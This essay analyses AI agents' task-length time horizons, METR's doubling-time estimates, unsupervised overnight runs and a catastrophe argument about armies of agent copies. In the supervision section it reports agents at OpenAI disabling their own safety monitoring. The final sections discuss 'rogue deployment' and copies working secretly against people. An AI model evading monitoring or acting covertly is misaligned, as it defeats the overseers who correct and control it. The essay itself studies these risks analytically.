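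Against this, the word leads people to expect things that aren't so. It suggests that a pause will help, that an agent that has done badly on one job shouldn't start another today, and that the hundredth job of the week will be worse than the first. It also hides the size of the difference in recovery. Suppose a worker's hourly output falls by a tenth of its starting level for every hour worked, and a break of *R* hours restores it fully. If the worker does *T* hours between breaks, average output over all hours, working or not, is

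(*T* − 0.05*T*²) ÷ (*T* + *R*),

and the best value of *T* is √(*R*² + 20*R*) − *R*. A person who needs sixteen hours off should work for eight, and produces the equivalent of 4.8 full-speed hours a day. An agent with exactly the same decline, which needs six minutes to restart and read its notes, should work for about 79 minutes at a time and produces the equivalent of 20.8. That assumes the notes carry over everything that matters, and for an agent this is the assumption to worry about.

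The evidence so far favors that argument. Like tired people, agents can make more errors as a task goes on and appear to put in less effort. But they don't recover as tired people do, and the work doesn't leave a lasting change in the agent. Whether their decline spreads to unrelated tasks is untested. A manager who thinks of an agent as tired will look for a fresher one instead of checking the file it is working from.

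The difference from human fatigue is greatest when there are many copies of an agent. People on a night shift tire at different rates, so one of them may be alert enough to catch a colleague's slip. A thousand fresh instances that start from the same wrong note are all liable to make the same mistake, and replacing one with another doesn't help until somebody corrects the note.

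## How fast is the length of task that agents can finish growing?

In March 2025, the best AI agents had a 50% time horizon of about an hour on software tasks. By November 2026, the best public agents reached up to 27 hours. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, a pace at which it would reach a month of skilled human work by the end of summer 2027. Reanalyses of METR's data support the steep rise, at least for tasks that a computer can mark. Agents are much further behind on research work inside companies and on tasks that need judgement, and there is too little data to tell how fast they are catching up.

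### From test results to a trend line

METR gives people and agents the same instructions and the same means of doing each task, and a program scores the results. The log-logistic curve that METR fits to each agent's results can also be written in terms of the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing), with *t* as the task's human time in minutes:

ln(odds of success) = α − *b* × log<sub>2</sub>(*t*).

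A higher α means a more capable agent, and *b* is the amount by which each doubling of task length lowers the result. At 50% success the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so

50% horizon = 2<sup>α/*b*</sup> minutes.

An agent with α = 6 and *b* = 0.6, for example, has a horizon of 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours, and succeeds at 92% of one-hour tasks. Raising α to 6.6 doubles the horizon to 34 hours.

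To find the trend, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling has the same height, and draws a straight line through the points. If one model has a horizon of 4 hours and another, released eight months later, has a horizon of 16 hours, the horizon has doubled twice and the doubling time is four months. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR doesn't use the release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't assume exponential growth. METR also compared different curves on the models released up to March 2025, and exponential growth fitted much better than linear or hyperbolic growth.

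### How the doubling time fell

METR originally estimated, in March 2025, that the length of task agents can finish had doubled every seven months since 2019, and noted that the pace might have picked up in 2024. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had thought that much more reinforcement learning might raise the length to eight hours by then, but GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours.

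In January 2026, METR released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The new tasks changed the estimated pace:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
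| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row barely reflects the new tasks, because METR did not run its oldest models on them and reused the earlier estimates. For the later periods, much of the change came from re-measuring the same models. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the line between them became steeper. METR thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so part of any measured acceleration depends on which tasks are in the test. METR gives an uncertainty range of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day figure.

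The November 2026 estimate of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is faster than the January figure for models since 2023 but slower than the one for models since 2024. It therefore shows that the fast pace has lasted, but not that growth has sped up again.

By early 2026, the test was running out of hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. When an agent can do most of the longest tasks, its 50% horizon depends on a handful of failures, and the choice of statistical method matters more. In March, METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones, and some estimates fell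 by up to 20%. In May, it began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The evidence for how long people take on long tasks was also weak. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the other 26. Paying several professionals to spend days on one task is expensive, and some of them fail to complete it.

The 27-hour figure comes from new and harder tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would be only 1.2 doublings in nine months, or one every nearly eight months, but Opus 4.6's true horizon on the old tasks could have been well above or below 12 hours. Two models that METR measured on the same tasks allow a cleaner comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November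 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months.

The same uncertainty has made forecasting difficult. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. After Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours. The November result is close to the January guess, although harder tasks may have lowered the result.

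### Extrapolating from 27 hours

If the horizon keeps doubling every *d* months, the time until it reaches *H* hours is

*d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*H* ÷ 27).

The table counts from November 2026 and compares METR's current pace with its original one.

| Length of task in human working time | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A week (40 hours) | 2 months, in January 2027 | 4 months, in March 2027 |
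| A month (160 hours) | 9 months, in August 2027 | 18 months, in May 2028 |
| A year (2,000 hours) | 22 months, in September 2028 | 43 months, in mid-2030 |

These dates are for tasks like METR's and for an agent that fails half the time. Horizons at higher success rates are shorter, so they would reach each length later.

An error in the starting point has a fairly small effect. If the true horizon today is half of 27 hours, every date comes one doubling time later, or 3.6 months at the current pace. An error in the pace matters more for later dates. The two columns differ by nine months for a month-long task and by 21 months for a year-long one.

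The doubling time may also change. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would reach a working month after 8.5 months and a working year after 17. It would pass every finite length within 36 months, the sum of all the shrinking intervals. If each doubling instead took 10% longer than the last, a working month would take 10 months and a working year 29. For the next year, the two scenarios would look almost the same on METR's chart. Moss found the same problem in the existing data, where four growth curves fitted METR's results equally well but gave very different forecasts.

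### What could bend the line

AI could speed up the research that improves it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this possibility with unusual access to the company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also thought much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

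The current doubling time of 3.6 months already includes any help AI has given so far, so it should not be halved because of that report. Only a further speed-up would change the forecast. If the pace doubled again, to one doubling every 1.8 months, agents would be able to finish tasks a working month long in under five months from now, and tasks a working year long in about eleven.

A shortage of computing power could prevent this. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a twofold speed-up rules out the strongest version of the objection, that research can't go faster without more chips for experiments. But the limit could still appear later, and some new training methods may work only at larger scales. More and better AI researchers would then have to wait for hardware.

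Reinforcement learning may also stop growing so quickly. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about Time Horizon 1.1, attributes part of the recent pace to companies rapidly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, and predicts slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once it makes up a sizable share of their computing costs. A developer that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can do ten times as much with 9% more computing power in total, but one that uses half would need 5.5 times its current total. The slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures by November. A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, the same rate that the post considered temporary.

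Long tasks may also be easier than their length suggests. Cotra points out that a person debugging one failing test can't usefully hand each line to a different colleague, because every choice depends on the last. But a month-long project can usually be divided into parts, and one that takes several people years almost always can. Cotra compares such projects to a hundred-question school test, which is really a hundred short tasks. If that is right, agents that could reliably do 80 hours of work might keep a project of any size going, with some managing and others doing the parts. The horizon would then rise very steeply or stop being a useful measure.

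That argument depends on reliability. An agent with an 80-hour horizon fails half of its 80-hour parts, and a project of 25 such parts would almost never succeed without checks and repeated attempts. Dividing the project well is also hard. Cotra suspects that splitting six months of work into parts that can each be done without understanding the whole project might itself be a two-month task. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring very large projects by the time a big team would need, since that counts only the work that has to happen in order.

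Nguyen and Fithian give a statistical version of the same warning. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with the time people need. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The tasks they analysed took people no more than about 30 hours, so their analysis can't show what happens beyond that. If difficulty levels off again among longer tasks, the horizon will jump without unusual progress in the models, but if difficulty rises more steeply, the horizon will stall even as the models keep improving.

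Some of the growth since 2023 came from crossing that easy stretch. The first GPT-4 models had horizons of about three and a half minutes on Time Horizon 1.1. But the rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 was entirely above 30 minutes and just as fast as METR's current trend. Nguyen and Fithian also scored each model's ability without converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's points.

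Agents could overtake people on long tasks sooner than the 50% trend implies, because people often fail such tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* estimates the task length beyond which an agent is less reliable than the people METR timed. This human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the usual 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. It grew faster because people's success rate falls more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer. With typical fitted curves for agents and people, and a human success rate of 50% on 90-minute tasks, an agent with a 50% horizon of three hours matches people on tasks of up to about 9 hours, and one with a six-hour horizon matches them up to about 56 hours. These figures depend on how often people fail long tasks, and METR has little data on that. They also compare agents with contractors new to the project, while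 a company would compare an agent with its own staff.

### How much do the human times matter?

METR treats each task's human time as exact, though it may be an average of only a few successful attempts or an expert's guess. For 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had no valid timing. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons are less certain. They could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which gives METR's latest figure a range from 12 to 62 hours.

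The doubling time is more reliable because an error that affects every task equally doesn't change it. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon is too, so the line on the chart is higher but has the same slope. In the extrapolation, a factor of 2.3 moves each date by about four months at the current pace and eight months at the old one.

One of ErnestScribbler's corrections raises the horizons. METR averages human completion times over successful attempts only, which leaves out people who gave up or got the answer wrong, many of whom would have needed longer. Correcting for this lengthens both the human times and the horizons by 28–47%.

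An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the estimated growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the times for long tasks are too low relative to those for short ones, and METR has underestimated the growth. Suppose METR timed the one-hour tasks correctly, but an ordinary professional would need 40 hours for a task it counts as 27 hours. The horizon would then have grown fortyfold since March 2025, doubling every 3.8 months instead of the 4.2 months that the uncorrected figures give. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

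Neither reanalysis shows whether METR's tasks resemble ordinary work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the horizons differed greatly. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress on several other measures of AI capability also sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. A critic writing for Transformer doubts that the other fields provide independent support, because many of the figures for how long their tasks take humans are guesses, the tasks are no more realistic than METR's, and AI companies train their models for all of them. Comparing the tests won't cancel out any errors they share.

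In some fields, the time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time had little connection with AI success in understanding videos, and a later study that found the same across a broad range of office and professional tasks. In such fields, an employer can't learn much from a longer horizon about which jobs an agent can do.

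### Work that needs judgement

Software suits METR's method because a program can usually check whether the result works. This also makes software suitable for training AI with reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score each attempt. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration it found may not extend to work whose quality is harder to verify, because its data come mostly from programming and mathematics.

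METR's November tests included some work of that sort. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested. They did worse at designing new tests of AI ability, which METR's researchers assessed, and at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

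Those two statements are hard to reconcile fully, but both imply that agents have improved and are not yet good at it. Neither gives a doubling time. A grade such as "borderline" doesn't convert naturally into hours, and the graders' standards may change from one year to the next. Matt Putz, who works on METR's measurements, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

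METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially, even on software work, when a person assesses the whole result. A program that passes its tests may still lack documentation or fit badly with the rest of the code, so a colleague would have to finish the job.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

Companies that build AI can observe their agents doing real work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

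A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gave a more modest figure, with agents succeeding without help on 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate varied by type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on a model's training, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for running models efficiently.

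The September announcement and the November figure can both be right, since a system can do some tasks that take several days while failing many that take an afternoon. But an agent with METR's 27-hour horizon should succeed at roughly 83–90% of three-hour tasks, depending on the curve used, which is far above 46%. A 46% success rate at about three hours corresponds to a horizon of around two and a half hours, about a tenth of METR's figure.

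The increase since March gives a rough idea of the pace. If success falls with task length as it typically does in METR's data, a rise from 23% to 46% means the horizon nearly tripled in about eight months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's current trend and faster than its original one. A steeper or flatter success curve would give a doubling time anywhere from three to nine months, so the two percentages aren't enough to establish the pace. The tasks may also have become harder, since OpenAI says its agents are handling increasingly complex work, and researchers who see an agent succeed will tend to give it something harder next time. In that case, the two figures would understate the improvement.

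### Does real work lag far behind the tests?

Naam bases the case against the charts on comparisons of this kind, which showed a 33-fold gap at OpenAI and a 41-fold gap at Google. If a chart implies that an agent can reliably do a full day's work, dividing by 33 reduces that to about 15 minutes. Naam concludes that anyone who reads the charts as forecasts of what AI will do in the workplace is badly misled.

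As a warning about absolute horizon lengths, this is largely consistent with what METR has said about its own work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear definition of success, while real tasks often depend on unwritten context, such as a past meeting, a colleague's preferences or a quirk of the code.

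Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the project, while a company's estimate of two to four hours probably refers to staff who know it well. If a newcomer needs three times as long as an insider, METR's 27 hours would be 9 insider hours, and the tenfold gap at OpenAI would shrink to less than fourfold. The choice of success rate also matters. Naam compares horizons at 80% success, and if agents at work fail a fair number of easy tasks because the request was unclear, the 80% horizon will be very short even if the 50% horizon isn't.

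The way people choose which tasks to delegate could bias a company's success rate in either direction. Researchers may keep the easy tasks for themselves because explaining them takes longer than doing them, which would make agents look worse. Or they may delegate only the tasks they expect agents to complete, which would make agents look better. Nobody can convert the success rate into a general horizon without knowing how people chose. A horizon is also hard to convert into time saved. METR noted in January 2026 that working out how much an agent speeds up a person on a given task would require much richer data, such as screen recordings.

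If the gap is a constant factor of 33, or five doublings, real work would trail the charts by 18 months at the current pace, or about three years at the original one. A factor of 41 would add only a month or two. In that case, agents at OpenAI and Google in late 2026 can finish tasks about as long as those on the charts in the first half of 2025, and that length is growing just as fast.

If the factor is growing, the charts overstate the pace, because models would be improving faster on the tests than at real work. OpenAI's two figures suggest a somewhat slower pace, but they are too uncertain to confirm it. A better test would give each new model over a year or two the same set of real tasks from one company, with the times its own staff needed.

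### Skill and endurance in one number

An agent's horizon can grow because it makes fewer mistakes from the start or because its work holds up better as the run goes on. METR's number doesn't separate them. Suppose an agent's hazard starts at 0.2 per hour of human work and rises by a tenth of that starting value with every further hour. Its 50% horizon is the length *t* at which the total risk reaches ln 2:

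0.2*t* + 0.01*t*² = 0.693,

which gives about 3 hours. Now suppose that a newer model makes a tenth as many fatal errors at every point, so that its hazard starts at 0.02 and still rises by a tenth of its starting value each hour. Its horizon is about 18 hours. The chart would show a sixfold improvement, although relative to its starting level the newer agent declines exactly as fast as the old one.

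The newer agent even declines more over a typical task. Its hazard rises to 2.8 times its starting value by the end of an 18-hour task, while the old agent's rose to 1.3 times its starting value by the end of a three-hour task.

Removing the decline would also help the newer agent far more. If the hazard stayed constant, the old agent's horizon would rise only from 3 hours to 3.5, because it usually fails before the decline has much effect. The newer agent's horizon would rise from 18 hours to almost 35. If real agents resemble this example, a decline that hardly mattered when horizons were a few hours could become one of the main limits when they reach weeks.

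The scaffold also affects the measured horizon. When METR moved its tests from one software platform to another in January, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on the same tasks went from 122 minutes to 164, and o3's from 94 to 78. Both changes are within the margins of error, but the models themselves had not changed. METR also limits how many tokens an agent may use and checks whether the limit was high enough. A better method of compaction or a higher token limit could therefore lengthen a model's horizon without improving the quality of each stretch of its work.

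## How much of the round-the-clock advantage is left?

An agent that never stopped would work 4.2 times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week. Real agents get stuck, and at night nobody is there to notice. An agent that typically lasts two hours on its own would keep very little of that advantage, while one that typically lasts a day would still work about three times a person's hours. The value of those hours depends on the job, because some jobs need only one success out of many attempts, while in others a single serious mistake ruins the work.

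### A night without supervision

Suppose someone leaves an agent running at five in the afternoon and comes back at nine the next morning, sixteen hours later. During the night the agent may stall, for instance by repeating a failed command or by stopping to ask a question that nobody answers. It then does nothing useful until the person returns. If it stalls at a constant rate, and half of all runs stall within *M* hours, the chance that it is still working after *t* hours is 2<sup>−*t*/*M*</sup>. Adding up that chance over *W* unattended hours gives the average useful time:

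useful hours = (*M* ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2<sup>−*W*/*M*</sup>).

With a median of 8 hours, the first part of the formula is 11.5 hours, the average time to a stall if the run had no time limit. The agent lasts the whole night a quarter of the time, so the second part is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. Multiplying the two gives about 8.7 useful hours on average.

A normal week has four such nights and a 64-hour weekend. The last two columns of the table also include 40 attended hours, when someone restarts the agent as soon as it stalls.

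| Median time before a stall | Useful hours in a night | Useful hours in a weekend | Useful hours in a week | Compared with a 40-hour worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2.9 | 2.9 | 54 | 1.4 times |
| 8 hours | 8.7 | 11.5 | 86 | 2.2 times |
| 24 hours | 12.8 | 29.2 | 120 | 3.0 times |
| A week | 15.5 | 56.2 | 158 | 4.0 times |
| Never stalls | 16 | 64 | 168 | 4.2 times |

The two-hour agent gets no more done in a weekend than in a night, because it has almost always stalled by Saturday morning. An agent gets close to the full 4.2 only if its median is about a week.

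Assuming a constant hazard rate matters less than one might expect. If the rate instead falls during the night, following a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6, the nightly figures for the first three rows become 4.3, 8.6 and 11.5 hours.

Restarts matter more. If someone checks in once, at 1 a.m., and restarts the two-hour agent, its useful hours overnight rise from 2.9 to 5.4. A scaffold that automatically starts a fresh instance every two hours raises them to 11.5, provided that each instance leaves good notes and doesn't damage the files.

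The formula also assumes that a stalled agent does no damage. If it keeps editing files after going wrong, someone has to undo that work in the morning. With a two-hour median, running the agent overnight is worthwhile only if each hour of bad work takes less than about 13 minutes to undo. The limit is 71 minutes with an eight-hour median and about four hours with a 24-hour median.

An agent that carries on when it should stop and ask can be more dangerous than one that stalls. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents at OpenAI treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI did not yet have a satisfying explanation, but offered "benign" over-persistence as a possible one.

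### Hours on the clock and hours of work

The medians in the table are hours on the clock, whereas METR measures time horizons in human working time.

METR's latest figure of 27 hours is how long the work would take a person. An agent that works at five times human speed gets through it in 5.4 hours. If its risk of stalling depends on how much work it has done, its median time before stalling is 5.4 clock hours. The formula then gives 6.8 useful hours a night, compared with 13 if the 27 hours were clock time. In those 6.8 hours, the agent does what would take a person 34 hours.

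Doubling the agent's speed to ten times human speed would add little. The night's output would rise only from 34 human hours to 38, because the agent would reach the same difficulties in half the time and the median would drop to 2.7 clock hours.

A shorter horizon makes a much bigger difference. OpenAI's agents succeeded at delegated research tasks about as often as an agent with a horizon of two and a half hours would. An agent with that horizon, working overnight at five times human speed, produces 3.6 hours' worth of human work, less than one person does in an ordinary day.

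These estimates assume that a failed task stalls the agent. An agent with a long list of separate jobs can fail at one and start the next, so it stays busy all night, but the operator still has to check in the morning how many jobs it did properly. Little published data seems to exist on how long unattended runs last before they stall. An operator could measure this by checking the logs of overnight runs for when each one last made progress.

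### How much attention agents still need

The best evidence on supervision is OpenAI's September 2026 account of how its own researchers used agents. Over the previous six months, a human had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents produced.

If interventions come at a constant rate and a typical task in that group takes a person six hours, the median stretch between interventions is less than six hours of human work. At five times human speed, that is less than 72 minutes of clock time, which would put these agents below the first row of the table. However, agents don't always need the intervention. A researcher who is watching anyway may step in to change the plan or to save ten minutes, and the agent might have recovered if left alone.

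By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been shorter than the staff's working time. Much of the agents' running time probably comes from agents working side by side during the day, because a growing number of researchers run four or more at once, though one agent per person running day and night would give almost the same ratio (24 ÷ 8 = 3). The ratio also counts unproductive hours, such as a night spent repeating a failed command, and these still use tokens. The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers.

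Newer models seem to need less human attention for the same result. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each person had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which gives a model extra training. Participants using Fable 5 matched the eight-hour results of Opus 4.6 after about 4.4 hours. At that rate, one person could do about 1.8 times as much of this work in a day, but matching those results still took more than half a working day.

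### One success or every step

An agent looking for a flaw in a piece of software might make a new attempt every half hour, with a 2% chance of success each time. In a sixteen-hour night it makes 32 attempts and has a 48% chance of finding a flaw. Over a 64-hour weekend it makes 128 attempts, and the chance rises to 92%. If the scaffold gives each attempt a fresh instance and a half-hour limit, a stall wastes only that attempt.

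An agent running a business might have a 2% chance in every half hour of making a mistake it can't undo, such as spending the rent money on unwanted stock. It would get through the night without such a mistake 52% of the time, and through the weekend only 8% of the time. Longer hours therefore put the business at greater risk, whereas they help the searching agent even though it fails at 98% of its attempts.

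Repeated attempts help a search only if a person or program can recognise a success. A computer can check a formal proof, and a tester can confirm that a software flaw is real. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. If an agent proposed a thousand directions overnight, somebody would still have to read them all.

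Repeated attempts also help only if each one has some chance of reaching the answer. Suppose the agent has a 4% chance per attempt on half of all programs and no chance on the other half. Its average is still 2%, but a weekend of attempts succeeds only 50% of the time, and running for another month would barely change that.

Cyberattacks show what tireless repetition can already do. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a November 2026 blog post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, addresses a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Alexander Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the agency found AI was making attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agency told organisations to prepare for an attacker that "never needs a break and never gets tired of asking". It also found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses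 and that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly all of what it had seen.

An attacker needs to find only one forgotten weakness, so it can fail many times and still succeed. Such persistence is easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future tools may be harder to detect.

Defenders can repeat a search too. Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that AI helps people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). But once a hospital finds a flaw, it has to repair its software while keeping its records and appointments working, and one bad repair can do as much harm as an attack. This may partly explain why David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, as Martin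 reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Chismon also considers autonomous defensive systems too immature to rely on.

### Does the decline defeat the catastrophe argument?

The argument about an army of copies assumed workers as capable as people, working all the time. A sceptic can answer that agents that need help with most half-day tasks are nothing like that. To gather money, servers and allies, the agents would have to get many steps right over many months, without help from the people they were working against. In a recent small test of whether leading agents could make money, all fifteen businesses they launched in November lost money.

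To defeat the argument this way, the sceptic would have to show that a catastrophe requires long, unbroken work and that fresh instances and checks can't substitute for endurance. The decline doesn't prevent every dangerous first step. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and in its *Progress Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the companies' own agents had the means and a motive to launch a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without people knowing. Keeping one going for months would take much longer than starting it, so stalls, lost plans and bad notes would matter far more.

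Defenders of the argument can reply that it concerns more capable agents than those of 2026. Karnofsky's calculation starts from systems with the abilities of a capable person, and an agent that stalls after two hours doesn't yet have them. A single instance also doesn't have to last, because another can take over. The new instance has the same weights, so it has the same tendencies from training, but it can continue a plan the old instance made during its run only if the old instance left a record of it.

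This reply needs evidence that horizons will keep growing on work without automatic checks, and that a chain of instances can stick to one plan for months with nobody correcting the notes. The evidence for continued growth is better than the evidence for such a chain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research there from speeding up further over the next year. But the estimated speed-up falls from about 2 times to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where agents already do best.

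The two-week compiler project is a useful precedent for the chain of instances, but Carlini redesigned the set-up when the agents got stuck. Anyone making an argument about future systems should also state what would count against it. For example, the reply would look much weaker if agents could still manage only a few hours of messy, unsupervised work in 2028.

Working hours may also hardly matter to the argument. Ten thousand copies at ten times human speed, working 4.2 times a person's hours, do the work of 420,000 people. If stalls cut the multiple of hours from 4.2 to 1.4, the copies do the work of 140,000. Running three times as many copies would make up the difference, so a developer with enough chips doesn't much need any one agent to keep working overnight.

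This is right about work that splits into short, independent pieces, but extra copies also need extra restarts. If each copy restarts as soon as it stalls, *N* copies produce

*N* × ln 2 ÷ *M*

stalls an hour. With a two-hour median, a thousand copies stall about 347 times an hour. If a person needs five minutes to deal with each stall, the work keeps 29 people busy at any moment. With a 24-hour median, two or three people are enough. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would keep almost nine million people busy with a two-hour median, and more than 700,000 even with a 24-hour one.

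Agents could restart one another when they stop, and in simple cases a script can do it. But a large group of copies working in secret couldn't ask people for help, so they would have to notice one another's mistakes as well as when one of them stops. Anyone who thinks the number of copies matters more than how long each can work therefore has to show that the dangerous work divides into short pieces and that the copies can supervise one another. The search for software flaws largely meets the first condition, but running a company for a year doesn't, because December's work depends on what happened in November.
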